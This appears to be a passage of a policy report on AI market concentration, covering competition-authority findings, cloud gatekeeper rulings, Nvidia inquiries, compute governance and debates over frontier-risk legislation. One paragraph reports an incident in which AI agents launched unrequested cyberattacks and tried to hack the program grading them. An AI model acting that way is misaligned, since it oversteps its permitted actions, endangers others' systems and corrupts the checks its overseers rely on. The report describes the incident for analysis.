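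The authority recommended public supercomputers as an alternative to the large clouds, and wanted governments to open them to private companies for a fee. Researchers can already use them for free if they publish their work, and a French university team trained a bilingual model this way. But the machines are small. The main French one, Jean Zay, was adding 1,456 H100 chips in 2024, about 6 per cent of the number in one of the two clusters that Meta used to train Llama 3. Researchers also get access for only weeks or months at a time, so a start-up can't use a public machine to serve customers. One respondent said many French start-ups trained their models on a public supercomputer and then went to Amazon or another private provider to run them.

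The authority agreed with the critics that publishing a model's weights helps companies adapt it but does little to help them train a new one. It also warned that a developer might release models openly at first and restrict access once customers depended on them. It cited the 2023 paper by Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, so its agreement with the AI Now Institute on this subject isn't fully independent.

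The French competition authority has since looked at two newer barriers. Its December 2025 study treated access to energy as a key part of competition between AI providers, according to Mondaq's *French competition authority's new thinking*. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* describes a July 2026 opinion on AI agents, for which the authority built its own agents and tested them with 550 shopping requests. The opinion found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market. Even if the three had equal shares, the HHI would be at least 84² ÷ 3, or about 2,350.

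That concentration supports the critics' fears about agents, although two of the three leaders are newer companies that don't own any of the big clouds.

### The European Commission

The Commission's first work on AI and competition was tentative. It called for contributions in January 2024, held a workshop, and published a policy brief that September. The brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), says that competition concerns could arise over data, accelerators, cloud capacity, technical expertise, and how AI services reach customers. It does not accuse any company of causing harm, and Bristows' *EU Commission puts generative AI under the competition law microscope* notes that it isn't the Commission's official position.

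The European Commission's cloud investigations have had a much firmer result. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules on "gatekeepers", companies whose services are an important route between businesses and their customers. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations, one into Amazon Web Services, one into Microsoft Azure and one into whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing. It reached preliminary findings against both services in June 2026. On 8 December it designated them, making them the first cloud services subject to the law, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

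The Commission normally relies on numerical thresholds. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives these as at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. They don't work well for cloud computing because it is unclear how many users to count. A hospital may be one Azure customer even though thousands of staff and patients depend on its systems.

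The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the services also fell short of the revenue criteria. Revenue can't have been the obstacle, because a company with a market value of at least €75 billion meets the financial test whatever its revenue, and Amazon and Microsoft are each worth many times that.

Because the user numbers fell short, the Commission had to base its case on market evidence. Kitson (2026), in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*, reports that it investigated jointly with the Dutch competition authority. The Commission found that the two clouds were the largest in the EU, that other businesses had come to depend heavily on them, and that proprietary features made it difficult to leave. These findings are strong official support for the critics' claim about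 dependence. They are weaker evidence about prices, because the Commission can designate a gatekeeper without showing that customers pay too much.

The Commission also argued that the two companies' large investments in AI services were reinforcing their position, whereas the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Both may have been right when they decided, since the largest AI contracts came after the CMA's decision.

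Amazon and Microsoft now have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue if they don't. They must let customers move data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services offered through their clouds. These duties are tougher than the voluntary commitments the CMA accepted from the same companies. But Kirkwood points out that legislators wrote few of the DMA's other rules with cloud computing in mind. The third investigation, which is still open, could show whether the law needs changing.

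Much of the AI industry remains outside these rules. Hausfeld's *The EC's Competition Policy Brief on competition in Generative AI* notes that the DMA doesn't cover the generative AI services of companies the Commission hasn't designated. In 2024 France's competition authority asked the Commission to consider designating the marketplaces through which cloud companies sell access to AI models. Amazon and Microsoft run their marketplaces on the clouds the Commission has now designated, so the December decision may partly meet that request.

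### Japan, South Korea, India and the OECD

The Asian studies are also mostly about risks. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper in October 2024, collected comments and interviewed companies, then issued "version 1.0" of its report in June 2025. The report considered whether companies might restrict access to chips and data, favour their own AI services, or use partnerships to acquire a competitor's staff. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

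South Korea's Fair Trade Commission surveyed companies for its December 2024 policy report, which also described possible abuses, such as forcing customers to buy AI services along with other products. Two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The country's companies profit from one of the most concentrated stages of the supply chain but depend on American firms at other stages.

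The Competition Commission of India published a market study in October 2025, which an outside institute carried out using surveys, interviews and existing research. The study paid more attention than the European authorities did to how ordinary businesses use AI, especially the danger that pricing software could help them collude. Its main advice to companies was to audit their own AI systems. It is therefore less useful for judging claims about chips and cloud computing.

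The OECD, a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, has also examined competition in AI infrastructure. It can't enforce competition law, and it relies heavily on what national authorities tell it. France's submission to the OECD, for example, restates the findings of the 2024 opinion. The French authority had consulted the European Commission, the FTC, the CMA and Portugal's authority while preparing that opinion. Agreement among all these bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than the same number of independent reports would provide.

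### Official inquiries into Nvidia

Several governments have investigated Nvidia, but none of the main inquiries into its conduct is known to have ended in a final ruling against it.

In France, investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and later opened a dedicated case. The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* reports that the case concerns dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Both concerns also appear in the 2024 opinion. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations said the inquiry was nearing its end, but the authority had not issued a statement of objections, the formal accusation that a company can contest. Reuters had reported in 2024 that the authority was preparing to charge Nvidia.

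If it brings charges, a separate panel will hear Nvidia's defence and decide the case, which could take another year or more. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. A tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 alone would be about $11.6 billion. The panel could accept binding promises instead.

China's market regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company had violated the country's anti-monopoly law. The case involved conditions China had imposed when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020. The regulator said it would investigate further and published little of its reasoning. Two months later the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade deal. The case is poor evidence about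 competition, whatever its merits, because governments can negotiate it away.

The European Commission's only formal decision on an Nvidia deal in this period came in December 2024, when it unconditionally cleared the purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers share GPUs between tasks. That was a merger ruling, so it doesn't settle whether Nvidia abuses its position in chips. The EU's designation of two cloud companies isn't a finding about Nvidia either.

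American officials are still asking questions about the Hugging Face and Groq deals. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia could also face a lawsuit over the financing it arranges to help neoclouds buy its chips. Such a lawsuit would be the first court test of the critics' argument about circular spending.

### The authorities' findings compared

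The table compares the French and EU findings with those of the CMA and the FTC's partnership study. "Not examined" means the authority reached no conclusion on the claim, even if it mentioned the subject.

| Critics' claim | France | European Commission | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia dominates AI chips | Qualified: "appears" dominant, no ruling | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
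| A few companies dominate the cloud | Supported | Supported for Amazon and Microsoft | Supported for Amazon and Microsoft | Not examined |
| AI strengthens the leading clouds | Qualified: a risk | Supported | Qualified: limited effect by 2025 | Not examined |
| Cloud credits lock in start-ups | Qualified: a risk, not measured | Not examined | Qualified: no harm found so far | Not examined |
| Partnerships give investors power over developers | Qualified: depends on the investor's rights | Qualified: Microsoft had no lasting control of OpenAI | Qualified: Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but Google had none over Anthropic | Qualified: influence varied between deals |
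| New developers need a large technology partner | Qualified: high barriers, with some ways round them | Not examined | Qualified: more efficient models might reduce the need | Qualified: supported for OpenAI and Anthropic only |

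## What market concentration implies for claims about frontier risk

Competition authorities studied chips, cloud services and AI partnerships to look for harm to customers and rivals. They did not ask whether AI might cause a catastrophe, so their findings bear on that question only if a further argument connects the two, and the AI Now Institute has made one.

### The AI Now Institute's argument, step by step

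The AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025), the first chapter of *Artificial Power*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task. The institute thinks that promises of AGI and warnings about it support the same picture of a supremely capable technology. Its case against the warnings has five steps:

1. People who warn of existential risk make AI systems look all-powerful, although the systems are flawed.
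2. This picture attracts investment and encourages people to use AI.
3. It also supports the idea of an arms race, in which the United States must keep a dangerous technology from China.
4. Policy debate narrows to whether AI should go faster or slower.
5. The dominant firms become stronger.

| Step | What the market data show | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI looks all-powerful | Nothing | Surveys of people before and after they read the warnings |
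| 2. Investment and use grow | Both have grown, but the data don't show why | Investors' records, share prices after prominent warnings |
| 3. An arms race | Export controls have changed who sells chips in China | Officials' reasons for controls and subsidies |
| 4. Debate narrows | Nothing | Counts of hearings, bills and officials' time |
| 5. Dominant firms gain | They have grown enormously, but their market shares have changed less | Lobbying records, effects of rules on new companies |

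The market data therefore support the claimed outcome much better than the claimed causes. Investment has risen, but so has revenue, which grew about fourteenfold in a year at Anthropic. Investors would have noticed that growth without any talk of extinction.

The link to the arms race is also doubtful. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West (2026) told a Senate committee about federal help for the industry, including a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. But President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). His administration dismisses the warnings but supports the industry anyway, so it must have other reasons. Export controls, which the institute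 partly blames on risk narratives, have also cost Nvidia most of its Chinese business and given Huawei a protected market.

Even if debate has narrowed, the AI Now Institute has had plenty of attention for its own concerns. Besides the Senate testimony, its list of press coverage (AI Now Institute, 2026) includes a *New York Times* roundtable on AI rules and a public assembly with the mayor of New York. Nobody knows how much more attention it would have had if fewer people had been discussing extinction.

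Some of the best evidence for the institute's argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that it can pull other companies towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic, whose founders were worried about AI, now owes the three largest cloud providers at least $276 billion. Concern about risk did strengthen the dominant firms in this case, but mainly by leading worried people to build a company that became a large customer of those firms. The institute's five steps don't include that mechanism.

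### Likelihood, priority and policy

Critics draw at least three conclusions from this kind of argument, each of which needs different evidence: that a catastrophe is unlikely, that governments give it too much priority, and that policies justified as preventing it favour established companies.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. Even if the industry did spread the story for profit, that wouldn't make it false. A company that sells flood barriers has a motive to exaggerate the danger of floods, whether or not the danger is real.

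A little probability theory makes this more exact. Suppose somebody puts the chance of a serious danger at 10 per cent, and thinks AI companies would issue warnings with a probability of 80 per cent whether or not the danger was real. After hearing a warning, that person should put the chance at:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 10%

The warning is not evidence either way, so the estimate of risk should not change. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn of danger when there is none, which is hard to believe. Market concentration may also make some dangers worse. The AI Now Institute argued in its 2023 guide that concentration encourages cloud companies to release products before they are ready.

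The behaviour of AI systems is much better evidence about frontier risk than market concentration is. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast comes from someone who sells AI, but the incident happened, and other researchers can study it.

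Two of the AI Now Institute's own scientists make stronger arguments that don't depend on market shares. Boyan Milanov blames rogue behaviour partly on AI companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice. If that is right, ordinary precautions might prevent much of the harm. Heidy Khlaaf separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to engineers' established methods for assessing risk.

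A person can accept that frontier risk is real and still think it gets too much attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Market concentration is another problem competing for that attention. But to show that governments have the wrong priorities, critics would need to compare how bad each problem is, how much officials can do about it and how much they are already doing.

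They would also need to show that attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. This is plausible within a single agency. For example, the FTC's inquiry into the dangers of AI to consumers may use staff who could have followed up its partnership study. It is less plausible for the CMA's cloud panel, which had no role in AI safety.

The claim that future risks are too hypothetical to deserve priority is awkward for the AI Now Institute. Myers West warned senators that a bursting AI bubble could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, and urged Congress to act before a crisis. That is also a severe harm that may never happen. The institute can reasonably argue that financial crashes have more precedents, but that argument is about the quality of evidence, and new evidence about AI could weaken it.

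Concentration is most relevant to the conclusion about policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Rules can entrench dominant companies by imposing fixed costs. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04 per cent of annual revenue from a developer earning $50 billion, but 20 per cent from one earning $100 million.

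Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The same audit would cost a company just over that threshold 4 per cent of its annual revenue.

The effects of earlier technology rules suggest that critics are right to worry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. A week after it did, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. A similar study of AI laws, together with records of what each company lobbied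 for, would be far better evidence than market shares alone.

### Whether AI's powers are exaggerated

The AI Now Institute often pairs its claim about concentration with one that AI is much less capable than companies say. In 2025, it cited scholars who argue that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made, because AI "cannot, in fact, create". It also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, as testing only a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions.

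That objection to FrontierMath was reasonable, since a model can do well on problems with known answers without discovering anything. Open conjectures are a harder test, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved one that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

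In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of how hard it is to find approximate answers. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If "create" has its ordinary meaning, the claim that AI cannot create is now false.

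These proofs don't refute everything the institute has said about exaggeration. Companies often can't tell whether an AI system has improved their business, whereas a proof can be checked line by line. Myers West cited a June 2026 study by the consulting firm Bain, in which nearly 40 per cent of companies said AI had cut costs by significantly less than they expected. Myers West's other example, Uber, is less clear. The company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and one of its executives said the cost was getting harder to justify, but such fast spending also suggests that staff found a lot of uses for AI.

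The proofs remove one reason for dismissing the danger, namely that the systems are too limited to do anything remarkable. They do not show that a catastrophe is likely, since a system that can prove theorems may have no tendency to attack computers.

The claim about concentration doesn't depend on AI being weak. Myers West argued that concentration creates economic dangers "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts". Better AI makes the case more urgent, because control over a system that can do original research is worth more than control over one that recombines existing text.

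### Compute governance

Researchers who worry about frontier risk cite the same concentrated supply chain, but many see it as an opportunity to regulate AI through computing power, an approach known as compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies make them.

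The two camps share some sources. The AI Now Institute's projection that computing costs could exceed US GDP comes from a blog post by Heim, and the institute's guide includes a chart from work led by Jaime Sevilla, a founder of Epoch AI.

A simple scheme might require chip designers to report large sales to a regulator, and cloud companies to report customers that rent more than a certain amount of capacity. The regulator would compare these reports with the training runs developers have declared. If a developer hid a run or ignored a safety rule, its suppliers would have to stop serving it. Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a register of their chips alone would cover most of it. If 500 companies owned the same chips, the regulator would need many more inspectors.

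Export controls already work in a similar way. According to the AI Now Institute's guide, the Dutch government can restrict China's chip production by controlling one company, ASML, which needs official approval even to repair certain machines in China.

Compute governance has a technical weakness because the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls quickly. A limit on large training runs might catch a dangerous model when only the leading developers could build it, but miss a model of similar ability a few years later. Such a limit could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not for long without other measures.

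Safety researchers also treat concentration itself as a danger. The International AI Safety Report (2025), by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists market concentration and single points of failure among the risks of general-purpose AI. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. The AI Now Institute's guide makes almost the same point about cloud computing.

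Others worry more about political power. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Amodei's description of AGI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Barak asked who would rule this country and warned against accepting AI dictators. In this argument, worrying about concentration is the same as worrying about powerful AI, so the AI Now Institute is wrong if it thinks people must choose between them.

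The critics reply that rules built around a few suppliers could make those suppliers' dominance permanent. The guide mentions a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell chips only to companies that can show they use them safely and ethically. If Nvidia had to decide who qualified, it would gain an official reason to turn customers away. A government that relied on Nvidia's records might also be reluctant to break the company up or help a rival, since either would give the government more companies to monitor.

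This conflict is real, and Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed rules could centralise power. But much depends on how the rules are designed. A public regulator could decide who qualifies, and the law could require suppliers to serve every approved customer on the same terms. The AI Now Institute's guide cites such non-discrimination rules as a historical remedy for monopoly power over infrastructure. The Chinese case also shows that restrictions can create competitors as well as protect incumbents.

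### The lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The employees wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei's essay of 12 September called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day.

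Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

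The case is difficult because a joint slowdown can serve both safety and profit. The table gives made-up profits for one of two identical companies.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | 10 | 15 |
| **Company slows down** | 5 | 12 |

The company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. But both would earn 12 instead of 10 if they slowed down together, partly because they would spend less on research. A company that feared a catastrophe would want an agreement to slow down, and so would one that only wanted higher profits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is reassuring to investors, but it is also close to what the critics suspect.

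The terms of any agreement would be more informative than the companies' motives. A limit on dangerous training methods that outside inspectors can check looks like a safety measure, while an agreement on prices or the release dates of ordinary products looks like a cartel. It would also matter who had to obey. If only the leaders slowed down, cheaper rivals would catch up and the leaders' profits would fall, but the leaders might keep their positions if everyone had to slow down.

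So far the public evidence of an agreement is thin. Under the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint must go beyond similar behaviour by competitors and include facts that plausibly suggest they agreed. Public replies to an essay may show that executives liked an idea without showing that they promised one another anything. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies needn't wait for one.

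The lawsuit supports the critics' view that a few companies shouldn't decide the pace of AI among themselves. But it counts against the idea that fear of catastrophe always helps those companies. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, used frontier risk as an argument against the industry's largest firms, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case without relying on antitrust law. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have government authority, and Karpf doubts that evaluators without it would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk, many would eventually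 apply for jobs at the company. This objection is about incentives, so it would apply even if the danger from AI were very large.

### Safety advocates and Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A leaked bill is unusually good evidence of what a company wants from the law, because its terms are much more precise than an essay's.

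The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

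People who take catastrophic risk very seriously were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. An evaluator that found serious problems would risk losing its next customer to a less thorough one.

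The court would also have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, without letting the Commerce Department set standards as the technology changed. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on companies' security.

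Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft translated existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill needn't contain a company's ideal rules, but considers this one unacceptable as a starting point.

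The draft is good evidence that policies made in the name of frontier risk can favour the companies they cover. Its cheap audits and high bar for government action would help every frontier developer, including a new one, whereas critics usually worry about strict rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The public would be the main loser if a dangerous model stayed on the market.

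Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from a hostile administration. That is plausible, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A company may sincerely fear both AI and the officials who would regulate it, and write a bill that does more to protect against the officials than against AI.

The reaction also shows why frontier-risk advocates and AI companies should not be treated as one group. The advocates read the bill closely and attacked it because they believed in the danger. In November, after the criticism, Amodei proposed legislation in his second essay, with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, Lifland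 (2026) called the proposal a step in the right direction but not enough.

The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A pause would cost the leading developers a great deal, because investors have valued them on the expectation of rapid progress. It might still protect them from new competitors if they could keep selling their existing models while nobody else was allowed to train a better one. Lawmakers could limit that advantage by letting other developers catch up to the level where the leaders stopped.
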